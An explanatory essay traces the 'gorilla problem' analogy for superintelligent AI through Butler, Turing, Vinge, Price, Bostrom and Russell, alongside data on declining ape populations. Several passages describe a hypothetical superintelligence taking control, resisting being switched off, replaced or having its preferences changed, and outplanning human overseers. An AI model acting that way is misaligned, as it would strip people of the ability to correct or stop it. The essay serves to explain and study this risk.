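# The Gorilla Problem: The Fate of the Apes as an Image in Writing on AI Risk

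## What the gorilla problem is

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans could keep control of their future alongside machines more intelligent than they are. Gorillas and humans descend from the same African apes, but humans became far more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people do with forests, guns and money. If people build machines that outthink them by a similar margin, human survival could depend on what the machines do.

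The name comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence. The two are different, since a species could stop being the most powerful on the planet and still run its own affairs. Gorillas have lost their supremacy and most of their autonomy, and Russell supposes that if they could talk, they would have a very negative opinion of their situation. Russell and Norvig make the same comparison in the opening chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a standard university textbook, where they describe gorillas as having "essentially no control over their future". Writers on AI safety call the underlying argument the second species argument: humans dominate other species through superior abilities,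 so a more able AI would dominate humans.

The machine Russell has in mind is a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. By 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the leading Go players Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, but Russell thought at the time that superhuman general intelligence still required several breakthroughs. Machines now outdo leading human experts on a much wider range of tasks, but a machine that outdoes them at nearly everything is still hypothetical.

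The control problem is how to make machines more capable than humans act as humans want and stay open to correction. Russell describes it more strongly, as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us", and he means the reader to notice that this sounds close to a contradiction. The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can stay in charge, and the control problem is the engineering and political job of making sure that they do.

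Failure at that job would be an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Gorillas illustrate the second possibility better than the first, because they still exist, in some places in growing numbers, but have no say over their future.

In the study of communication, framing means presenting a subject so that some features stand out and suggest a cause, a judgement or a remedy. A writer who introduces advanced AI through gorillas emphasises the gap in intelligence and encourages readers to worry about who decides. Introducing the same machines as a new kind of power station or employee would raise different worries.

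### Who stands for whom

An analogy has a source, the familiar case one reasons from, and a target, the case one reasons about. Here the source is apes and humans, and the target is humans and AI.

| In the source (apes and humans) | In the target (humans and AI) |
|---|---|
| Gorillas | Humans |
| Humans | AI more intelligent than humans |
| The common ancestor of gorillas and humans | The people who build AI |

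The comparison is easy to garble in retelling because humans appear in both columns, as the dominant species in the gorilla column and the dependent one in the AI column. They also have two roles in the AI column, since the people who build AI belong to the species that might come to depend on it.

The last row is the least obvious. Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas "created" the human lineage, and adds in brackets that they did so accidentally. *Can We Really Control AI?* (Shah, 2024), an editorial by an information scientist at the University of Washington, explains that the gorillas had no say, and that Russell wants readers to ask whether gorillas would have allowed the human branch to start if given the choice. AI developers, unlike the gorillas, do have the choice. Shah also notes that a silverback can lift and throw far more than any human weightlifter, so strength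 is not what put humans in charge.

### When the branches parted

Russell has published two dates for the split between the gorilla and human lineages. The textbook puts it at about seven million years ago, and *Human Compatible* at around ten million. Shah repeats the second figure, and Thomas Hemphill quotes it in his review of *Human Compatible*.

Ten million years ago is the better estimate for when the gorilla and human lineages separated. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents near-complete genomes for six ape species. It dates the split between gorillas and the line leading to humans and chimpanzees to 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, and the later split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million. An earlier paper, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024), gives about nine million years for the gorilla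 split and about seven for the chimpanzee split. The textbook's date therefore fits the split from chimpanzees much better than the split from gorillas, though the difference doesn't affect the comparison.

Gorillas, chimpanzees and humans descend from a large population, which is a little more complicated than the textbook's single "now-extinct primate" or Shah's account of a mutation that started a new branch. No ape or generation of apes in that population could have noticed that it was founding a new lineage. Yoo and colleagues estimate the population's effective size at 132,000. (Effective size is the size of an idealised breeding population that would carry the same genetic variation, so the real headcount could have been quite different.) They also found that for an average of 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes, the family tree of a stretch of DNA need not match the family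 tree of the species. Geneticists expect that pattern when a large, varied population divides and then divides again while the old variants still coexist in it.

### How many apes are left

Russell claims that gorillas today have no future beyond the one that humans "deign to allow". Population figures are relevant to this empirical claim.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. The list's most serious category for species that still live in the wild is Critically Endangered, followed by Endangered. Both gorilla species, western and eastern, remain Critically Endangered, according to The Gorilla Organization's *Gorillas stay stable, but remain "Critically-Endangered"*. Each species has two subspecies, and three of the four are also Critically Endangered. The fourth, the mountain gorilla, is Endangered, according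 to Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered*.

Almost all living gorillas are western lowland gorillas. A decade-long study that Newswise reported in 2018 put their number in 2013 above 360,000, about a third more than earlier estimates, and found that it was falling by 2.7% a year. According to a table of *African great ape populations by range country*, the population had probably lost another 13% by the end of 2018, which matches that rate over five years. At the same rate, the population would be roughly 250,000 in 2026, though this is an extrapolation and not a survey count. IUCN (2016) placed the western gorilla in the top category under its criterion for rapid decline, which does not require a small population.

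The Cross River gorilla, the other western subspecies, is very rare. The *Abundance Annex* to *State of the Apes*, a 2024 conservation reference work, lists ten sites in Cameroon and Nigeria. Nine hold 50 animals or fewer each, so together they hold at most 450, and probably a good deal fewer. Surveyors have confirmed that gorillas live at the tenth site but have not estimated how many. Some of the surveys predate 2010, and in 2016 IUCN regarded the subspecies of the gorillas at one site, Ebo in Cameroon, as unsettled.

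In the east, fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain, all in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Their population fell by roughly 60% in about 20 years, according to *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), an announcement of a new IUCN assessment by the research museum Senckenberg.

Mountain gorillas live in two forests, one on the Virunga volcanoes along the borders of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, and the other in Bwindi, Uganda. The last completed counts, a 2015 census in the Virungas and a 2018 census in Bwindi, add up to 1,063 gorillas. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quotes a Ugandan wildlife official as saying preliminary data from a new census show an increase. The official gave no new total.

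Chimpanzees are relevant here because they are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, and this has not protected them. The species is Endangered. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* collects estimates for the four subspecies: about 52,800 western chimpanzees, 140,000 central, 181,000 to 256,000 eastern, and 6,000 to 9,000 in Nigeria and Cameroon, for a total of roughly 380,000 to 458,000. *Human-Borne Pathogens* (2022), a review of disease in wild apes, gives only 172,000 to 300,000 for the whole species, down from about a million at the start of the twentieth century.

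The two ranges do not overlap, which shows how rough ape counts are. Surveyors usually count nests rather than animals, and where gorillas and chimpanzees share a forest, they cannot always tell which species built a nest. The decline is less doubtful, at least for the western chimpanzee, the only Critically Endangered chimpanzee subspecies. It lost 80% of its population between 1990 and 2014, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (2026).

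### Why they declined

The fullest recent survey of threats to gorillas covers 70 sites from 2015 to 2025. *The APES Atlas*, an article in the journal of the gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, summarises what researchers and site experts reported. Hunting is the most widespread threat, followed by logging, agriculture and mining. Disease, roads and buildings, and the gathering of other forest products are also threats at many sites.

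These threats make one another worse. Logging roads let hunters into forest that used to take days to reach, so apes lose habitat to logging and are then hunted in the forest that remains. IUCN's *Regional action plan for the conservation of western lowland gorillas* (2014), which also covers central chimpanzees, describes a similar combination of poaching for bushmeat, disease and habitat loss, made worse by weak law enforcement, corruption and easier access to remote forest.

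The mix of threats varies from place to place. Across much of the range of Grauer's gorillas, armed groups control small-scale mines, and miners' camps bring bushmeat hunting with them. Cross River gorillas suffer mainly from hunting, logging and the spread of farms. The main threats to western chimpanzees are subsistence farming, poaching and industrial mining. Mountain gorillas live in small forests surrounded by dense human settlement, so they are at particular risk from human illnesses, visitors and nearby fighting.

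Hunters kill apes deliberately, but most of the other harm is a by-product of people seeking timber, cropland or ore where apes live.

### The mountain gorillas' recovery

Fewer than 620 mountain gorillas were left in the 1980s. There are now more than 1,000, and IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018. Senckenberg credits decades of coordinated work: guarded parks, law enforcement, veterinary care, cooperation across three borders and close dealings with the people who live nearby. Few wild animals get this much attention. According to the charity's survey, vets and daily monitoring were important to the recovery, and nearly every mountain gorilla site runs every category of conservation activity in the APES database.

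Tourists also pay to trek to the gorillas, and according to Xinhua nearby communities receive a share of the revenue, which gives them a reason to see the animals as a livelihood rather than a threat. But gorillas catch human diseases through close contact, and the Ugandan official ranks this among the biggest dangers they face. He also names insecurity in eastern Congo and changes in the vegetation that makes up more than 90% of their diet.

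The new IUCN assessment uses the Green Status, a newer scale than the Red List. The Red List measures the risk of extinction, while the Green Status measures how close a species is to full recovery across its native range. Mountain gorillas score 25% and Grauer's gorillas 15%, so even the mountain gorillas, the success story, are far from recovered. For the gorilla problem, the most useful part of the assessment is its scenarios, which consider how the animals would be faring if nobody had protected them and what would happen if protection stopped now. The assessors found that past protection had made a large difference even to Grauer's gorillas, whose numbers have held roughly steady in a few community-run forests. If protection ended, Grauer's gorillas would probably decline fast, and the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse.

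The history of the mountain gorillas is good evidence for the dependence that Russell describes, though of a less gloomy kind than the word "gorilla" may suggest. People nearly wiped them out, then other people restored their numbers at considerable expense, and the gorillas had no part in either decision.

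## How apes entered writing about intelligent machines

Since at least 1863, writers have compared how cleverer machines might treat humans to how humans treat animals. For most of that time, they used horses, dogs, cattle or rabbits rather than apes, and the choice affected the prediction, because people treat a horse very differently from a rabbit. Gorillas seem to have become a regular part of the argument only in the 2010s.

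### Butler's horses and Turing's rats

The English writer Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, dated 13 June 1863. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier, and Butler, who signed the letter "Cellarius", applied it to machinery. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were already building it. Humans, he wrote, would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

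Butler drew a cheerful conclusion from this. People treat their domestic animals kindly on the whole, he wrote, and machines would have good reason to treat people kindly too, since they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He thought humans would probably be better off domesticated than wild. His argument assumes that machines can't reproduce without help, and Butler conceded that they were already helping to make other machines. Yet near the end of the letter he demanded "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Because the tone is mocking, it's hard to say whether he meant the reassurance or the call to war.

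Butler's optimism doesn't apply to gorillas. Owners feed a horse because it works for them, but people mostly want gorillas' land or meat. Mountain gorillas are the apes most like Butler's horses, because tourists pay to see them.

Butler reworked the letter into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in about 1951 on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip humans, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He did not use animals to make the point. He expected objections from intellectuals worried about their jobs.

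Turing did use animals in another talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, humans as a species should feel greatly humbled. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. People don't worry about that, because they have lived alongside pigs and rats for so long without the animals getting much cleverer, but he thought machines might supersede us within a thousand years. Turing's animals therefore stand for the machines, not for humans as they do in the gorilla comparison.

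### Vinge's chimpanzees

Chimpanzees appear in a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The general-interest magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version that winter. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He called this point the Singularity and said that existing ways of predicting human affairs would stop working beyond it.

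Vinge mentioned chimpanzees in a reply to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had understood this runaway improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

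Vinge claims that less intelligent creatures don't give orders to more intelligent ones, which is narrower than the claims later writers used apes to make. He doesn't say here that chimpanzees depend on humans for their survival, or make any use of their kinship with us. They come last in a list that includes a bird, and his point would change very little without them.

Vinge's best analogy for the speed of the change also involves animals. They can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did the same at much higher speed would open a gap as large as the one between humans and "the lower animals". Vinge also imagines running a dog's mind very fast, and doubts that a thousand years of canine thought would add up to one human insight. The example suggests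 that superhuman intelligence might differ from human intelligence in quality as well as speed.

Vinge's use of the animal comparison is the most ominous and the vaguest. He says that human extinction may not be the scariest possibility, and asks readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals". He then imagines minds roughly equal to ours working as components inside larger systems, some of which only process signals. This is closer to the domestication Butler described than to anything that has happened to gorillas, though Vinge doesn't share Butler's cheerfulness about it.

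Vinge was pessimistic about keeping control because he thought a much faster mind would escape any confinement, and that competition would favour machines without strict built-in rules. But he pointed out that humans are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, a freedom that rabbits, robins and chimpanzees never had.

### The argument without the apes

The claim that intelligence put humans on top, and could put something else there, also spread without the comparison to apes. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, made it to academic readers in *Come in humans, your time is up*, published in *Times Higher Education* in March 1997. He wrote that humans enjoy a dominant role, with other forms of life "subservient" to them, and that this reign would end before long (Warwick, 1997). He put the reasoning most simply in an interview with Roy Christopher,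 published as *Kevin Warwick*, which contains nearly the whole of the second species argument. Humans dominate, he said, because they have intelligence and the power to do something with it, so anything with more of both would most likely be "in the driving seat".

Warwick's book on life under the machines includes a worst case in which they exploit people much as people have exploited cattle and draught animals, and he suggests that they might even hunt humans for sport. The Independent reported that he also told a meeting that humans can't rely on intelligent robots being nice when humans are not nice to less intelligent creatures.

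Butler had looked at much the same animals and seen kindness in how people treated them. Both men had evidence, since people feed and doctor their horses and slaughter their cattle. Writers mostly agree on what animals show about intelligence and power, but their conclusions about how the powerful treat the weak depend on which animal they pick.

*Just Another Artifact* (1998), an early reply to Warwick and Vinge by Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, attacked a different part of the comparison. It objected that computer programs are artifacts that people design for a purpose and control. Computers can magnify human mistakes, it argued, but so can levers and pulleys. Butler had treated the lever as the ancestor of a new form of life, whereas Bryson and Kime treated AI as a tool like the lever. Their objection applies to every version of the animal comparison, because no animal designed humans. Russell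 accepted this point nearly twenty years later but drew a very different conclusion from it.

In 2011, a warning about AI could still use the word "species" without naming a particular animal. Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen that August that AIs superior to humans would wipe humans out. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder attended, and her blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) records his wish for more attention to the danger of living with "a vastly more intelligent species".

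### Price's gorillas

The philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge announced the proposal in an article on 25 November 2012.

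In the article, Price uses gorillas to explain what competing with a dominant species for resources might be like. He says they are going extinct "not because humans are actively hostile towards them", but because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans and harm gorillas. He doesn't mention shared ancestors or what gorillas might think about their situation. The comparison is meant to correct the misunderstanding that machines would have to hate people to be dangerous.

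Price's point is mostly right about real gorillas. Hunting fits it least well, but a hunter who wants meat or money isn't hostile to gorillas the way a soldier is hostile to an enemy.

The gorillas were easily left out at this stage. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), an Associated Press report, describes Price's comparison as one between AI and the way humans have threatened "other animals" by spreading across the planet and using up resources. It keeps his reasoning but doesn't mention gorillas. Two months later, Price also left them out of his New York Times essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). He instead compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak whose height has barely changed for many thousands of years and which lets humans dominate the surrounding landscape. In this comparison, AI might reshape the mountain or build higher ones elsewhere.

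The essay does mention animals. Price says some species have benefited from human success, and he suggests cockroaches and rats. Humans didn't set out to help them, any more than they set out to harm gorillas. This complicates the gorilla story, because living under a more intelligent species is very bad for some animals and fine for others, and a writer who chooses gorillas has chosen a species that fared badly.

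Price's gorilla comparison appeared in print well over a year before Bostrom's better-known one. Price may not have been the first to think of it, though, because it is simple enough for several people to have come up with it independently.

### Bostrom's preface

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used gorillas in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), a long and fairly technical book that became a bestseller. The preface is written for any reader, and the argument takes only a few short paragraphs.

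Bostrom begins by arguing that humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The human advantage in general intelligence was modest, but it was enough to produce language, technology and complex social organisation, and it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last. If machine brains one day surpass human brains in general intelligence, he argues, the new superintelligence could become very powerful. Just as the fate of the gorillas now depends "more on us humans than on the ...", the fate of humanity would depend on what the superintelligence did.

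Bostrom's argument depends on the original human advantage being modest. If a small difference in brains eventually produced the present gulf between humans and gorillas, a machine wouldn't have to be godlike to create another. But the human advantage took a very long time and an enormous number of cooperating people to compound. The comparison with gorillas therefore can't establish how quickly a machine might repeat the process, a question to which Bostrom devotes a later chapter.

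His claim about the gorillas themselves is also fairly restrained. He says their fate depends more on humans than on them, which leaves them some influence over it. Russell and Norvig go further in their textbook, where they write that gorillas have "essentially no control".

Bostrom then notes in the preface that humans have one advantage over the gorillas, since they get to build the superintelligence. The book's publicity text says "we get to make the first move". In principle, people could build something that protects human values. In practice, Bostrom says, the control problem looks quite difficult, and people will probably get only one chance at it, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The comparison with gorillas shows what is at stake, but the human advantage is the reason for the rest of the book, and a reader who remembers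 only the gorillas will miss it.

*Superintelligence* has a second animal story, a fable printed before the preface. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg or an abandoned chick and raise it as a helper. One sparrow objects that they should first work out how to tame an owl, but most of the flock leaves to look for an egg because finding one seems hard enough. The sparrows deliberately seek out a more powerful creature, while the gorillas made no such choice but really do live at the mercy of a more intelligent species. Bostrom uses separate stories for the choice and the dependence, and Russell later used the gorillas to illustrate both.

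Bostrom reached a larger audience in 2015, through an interview on the American public radio network NPR in January and a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in March. The talk repeated the argument of the preface but used other apes instead of gorillas. To illustrate how modest the human advantage is, he showed the audience Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to use about two hundred symbols, beside the physicist Edward Witten. He said their brains were basically the same, though one was a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, he added, yet the fate of Kanzi and his kind depends much more on what humans do than on what the apes do.

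Later in the talk, Bostrom returns to the chimpanzees to answer people who think a dangerous machine wouldn't be much of a problem because someone could turn it off. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page on the research group's wiki, quotes his reply. He asks why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, have not "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they "certainly had reasons". Humans do have an off switch, he says, and he mimes choking. But he argues that it doesn't help the chimpanzees because humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

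Turing had suggested that a power switch might keep machines subservient, though human pride would suffer somewhat. Bostrom uses the apes to argue that the switch might not work at all, but chimpanzees are a weak test of this. No chimpanzee has ever understood that humanity as a whole was a threat, or held anything like the controls of a power station. Humans would start with both advantages. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the claim that a capable adversary would plan ahead, and that claim would be just as strong without the chimpanzee comparison.

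### Russell before the name

Russell, too, used a different comparison before he turned to gorillas. In *Human Compatible* he recalls first presenting his ideas on AI risk to the public in November 2013, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. The audience was mostly retired people without a scientific background. To make people notice a deadline they were ignoring, he asked the audience to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. Russell writes that there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

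Russell opens his 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, with gorillas. Writing for a large popular readership, he says that if gorillas had accidentally created humans long ago, "the now endangered primates probably would be wishing they had not done so". His gorillas regret what they made, which puts them in the position of AI researchers, whereas Price's were victims of indifference and Bostrom's were dependents. The example suggests that creating something smarter than oneself might be a mistake, and Russell immediately asks why, specifically, advanced AI would be a problem. He dismisses Hollywood's armies of evil conscious robots and says the real danger is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want.

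He was more candid about the comparison's limits in *Defining Intelligence*, a long conversation about his career published in February 2017 by Edge, a website where scientists discuss their work with other educated readers. He says that anyone who builds systems smarter than themselves will obviously have trouble controlling them. He asks the listener to imagine being a gorilla and consider whether its ancestors should have produced humans, which he says "probably wasn't such a great idea" from the gorilla's point of view.

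Russell brings this up while recalling 1994, when he was finishing the first edition of the textbook, and says the question of control was obvious even then. The image itself may not date from 1994, since he may be explaining an old worry with a newer illustration. By his own account, the final section of that edition, "What If We Do Succeed?", pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

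A few sentences later he concedes that the analogy is not exact, because gorillas "didn't consciously design humans". People also compare AI with superior aliens, but humans would not be consciously designing the aliens either. He adds that in 1994 he didn't have a good understanding of exactly why people would fail to keep control of AI systems.

Bryson and Kime had argued that fears of AI were exaggerated because machines are designed. Russell thinks that being designed changes the danger. A designer gives the machine an objective, and a very competent machine may achieve it in a way the designer hates. In the same conversation, he illustrates this with King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, two stories about people who get what they ask for. Gorillas could not have made this mistake, because they never gave humans an objective. The comparison with apes therefore cannot explain the danger,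 and Russell always explains it in other ways.

Design also gives him hope, because people who choose what the machines are for can try to choose better. In the Edge conversation he says the alternatives to solving the control problem are putting the brakes on AI or preventing the development of some kinds of system altogether. He thinks either would be extremely difficult because intelligent machines are worth so much money.

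### From comparison to name

Russell used the name "the gorilla problem" in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, in April 2017, two years before the book that made it familiar. He had just quoted Turing's remark that humans should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing's remark led into a comparison with pigs and rats, but Russell turned to gorillas instead. He showed them meeting to decide whether creating humans was a good idea and concluding that it was a terrible one. The audience laughed when he pointed out the "existential sadness" in their eyes.

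Russell uses the name "gorilla problem" for a "queasy feeling" about making something smarter than your own species. The only response to a feeling that general would be to stop working on AI, which he won't accept, partly because of the benefits and partly, he admits, because he is an AI researcher. So he says the problem needs to be defined more precisely, and introduces the King Midas problem, his name for the danger that a machine does exactly what it was told, with results nobody wanted. The King Midas problem explains how people could lose the control that the gorilla problem gives them reason to worry about.

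*Human Compatible* keeps this order, with the aliens in the first chapter and the gorillas in the fifth, "Overly Intelligent AI", where the gorilla problem comes before the King Midas problem. In that chapter Russell also returns to Butler's *Erewhon* and to Turing. He treats their warnings as discussions of the problem he has just named, although neither man wrote about gorillas in them.

Russell's definition of the gorilla problem changed between the talk and the book. In the talk, it is "the problem of creating something more intelligent than your own species", which describes a decision. In the book, it is the problem of whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy once the machines exist, which is an open question that an engineer can work on. The book's version suits Russell's purpose much better, because he wants to change how people build AI, while the gorillas would advise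 them to give it up. But his story about the gorillas is still about the decision, so it doesn't quite fit the new definition.

A name also makes a comparison easier to reuse. Price's gorillas disappeared within days because nothing tied his argument to them, and Bostrom could switch from gorillas to chimpanzees between a book and a talk without affecting his argument. After 2019 a writer could mention the gorilla problem and expect some readers to understand it without going through the brains, the ancestors and the shrinking forests. The AI Impacts page comes close to this when it quotes Russell's definition as a statement of the second species argument, since the quotation mentions apes only in the problem's name.

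Short quotations tend to leave out Russell's concession that gorillas did not design humans, and the phrase "gorilla problem" omits it entirely. The concession takes up half a sentence on Edge, and in the book it remains mainly as the remark that the gorillas' ancestors acted accidentally.

Other names remained in use alongside "the gorilla problem". The same AI Impacts page lists Russell's definition under "second species" and quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2024 that he often uses the species comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Carlsmith's version uses chimpanzees, which he says should be careful about inventing humans.

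## How textbooks, popular books and talks use the image

Russell and Norvig give the gorillas two sentences in a textbook of more than a thousand pages. Other writers who warn about AI have given apes anything from half a sentence to a couple of paragraphs, and some now use horses, hunter-gatherers or a chess program instead. Writers rarely base the argument on apes alone. They use apes to show what is at stake, and then need something else to explain how people would lose control.

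### The textbook's two sentences

The passage is in Section 1.5 of *Artificial Intelligence*, "Risks and Benefits of AI", the last section of the first chapter before the summary and historical notes. In the book's Global Edition, the chapter starts on page 19 and the section on page 49, so students who read in order reach the passage after about thirty pages on what AI is, where it came from and what it can do.

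Russell and Norvig mention the gorillas late in the section. They start with the benefits of AI, arguing that civilisation is a product of human intelligence and that machine intelligence could add a great deal to it. They then go through six nearer risks: autonomous weapons, surveillance and persuasion, biased decisions, lost jobs, accidents in systems such as self-driving cars, and cyberattacks. After these, they ask what would follow if researchers built machines more capable than people. They quote Turing's prediction that machines would take control, and add that the worry has spread with recent progress in AI and with books such as Bostrom's.

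Russell and Norvig then turn to the gorillas, in a paragraph of about 120 words. They write that "a general sense of unease" about creating superintelligent machines is only natural, and suggest calling this the gorilla problem. An extinct primate gave rise to two branches, one leading to gorillas and the other to humans. Today the gorillas "are not too happy about the human branch" and have essentially no control over their future. Russell and Norvig add that if success in AI means that humans cede control over their own future, then perhaps people should stop working on AI and give up its benefits. They call this the essence of Turing's warning.

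The textbook defines the gorilla problem as a feeling, which is how Russell described it in his 2017 talk. This is a weaker definition than the one in *Human Compatible*, published the year before the textbook, which posed the problem as a question. A feeling is an easy way to introduce the subject because students can hardly disagree with it, but it gives them nothing to work on.

The textbook's two sentences about gorillas also leave out intelligence, which is what makes the example relevant to AI. They describe two branches, one of which now has no control over its future, without giving the reason. Bostrom's preface explains the reason before mentioning gorillas. Readers of the textbook can easily infer it from the rest of the section, but a lecturer who copies only the gorilla sentences onto a slide will leave it out.

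The word "cede" is also slightly inaccurate, since gorillas never handed over control in the way AI developers might.

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig suggest that perhaps we should stop work on AI and give up the benefits it might bring. They don't argue against the suggestion at this point, but turn to a different question. In *Human Compatible*, Russell also considers a ban after introducing the gorillas, but rejects it because the economic and strategic reasons for building AI are too strong.

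### The turn to King Midas

Russell and Norvig write that people design AI systems, so if the machines take control, that would be "the result of a design failure". The sensible response, in their view, is to find out what could go wrong in the design. If superhuman AI were instead a black box from outer space, they write, it would be wise to open it with caution.

The discussion doesn't mention the gorillas after this point. Gorillas had no part in designing humans, just as people would have had no part in designing the black box from space. The textbook's reply to the black box therefore applies equally to the gorilla comparison, though the textbook doesn't mention this. Russell had conceded in his Edge conversation that gorillas did not design humans, and the textbook makes much the same concession through its example of aliens.

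To explain the failure, Russell and Norvig turn to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Wiener had seen a draughts program learn to beat its programmer. In 1960 he warned people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" to be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Russell and Norvig then recall the many myths in which someone asks a god or a genie for something, gets exactly that and regrets it. When there is a third wish, it is to undo the first two. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food, drink and family did too.

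The argument uses the gorillas to show what is at stake and the story of King Midas to show how things could go wrong. The gorillas never gave humans an objective, whereas Midas stated one that left out most of what he cared about, and it was granted in full.

The Midas story also leaves something out, because nobody overpowers Midas. In Ovid's version, the god lets him take the wish back, and he comes to little lasting harm. Russell and Norvig joke in a footnote that he should have included an "undo" button and a "pause" button in his wish. A badly chosen objective becomes a catastrophe rather than a nuisance when people can't stop the machine. The gorilla comparison adds a reason to fear that people might not be able to stop a machine more intelligent than they are. Wiener's warning covers both the wrong purpose and the inability to interfere.

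Russell and Norvig's proposed answer to the gorilla problem comes entirely from the Midas half of their discussion, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't suggest it. They want designers to stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine should instead try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain exactly what that is. They report a result that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by letting someone switch it off, since it will then achieve less. An uncertain machine can treat a person's reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something people don't want, so it expects to do better by letting them switch it off.

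Midas also returns in the second chapter, which discusses how to measure a machine's performance. In its example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up does best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The chapter suggests awarding points for a clean floor instead, but refers back to Midas to warn that designers may still choose the wrong purpose. It is much easier to write an exercise about this kind of mistake than one about gorillas.

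Russell and Norvig admit that almost all earlier AI research, and so almost all the technical material in their book, assumes a fixed objective. Students read about the gorillas and Midas, then spend most of the course learning to build the kind of machine that Russell and Norvig call a mistake.

The King Midas story also appears without the gorilla comparison. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), on the news site Live Science, presents an extract from *God AI*, a book by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. The extract applies the story to a badly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to do something disastrous.

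### Three books for general readers

The philosopher Toby Ord opens his popular book *The Precipice* (2020) with the danger humans pose to themselves, rather than with a rival species. He says their power has grown so great that they can destroy themselves for the first time, while their wisdom has barely grown. Ord's subject is existential risk in general, including nuclear war and pandemics. Gorillas would be a poor introduction to those two risks because neither involves a cleverer species.

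Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worries about control in *The Coming Wave*, first published in 2023. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract that his publisher posted for university teachers, introduces what he calls the containment problem with examples of inventors. Turing could not have predicted social media or cyberattacks, the people who built the atomic bomb could not stop a nuclear war, and Henry Ford could not stop a car accident. In these examples, inventors lose control of a technology because millions of other people use it, which can happen even when the technology is not smarter than they are.

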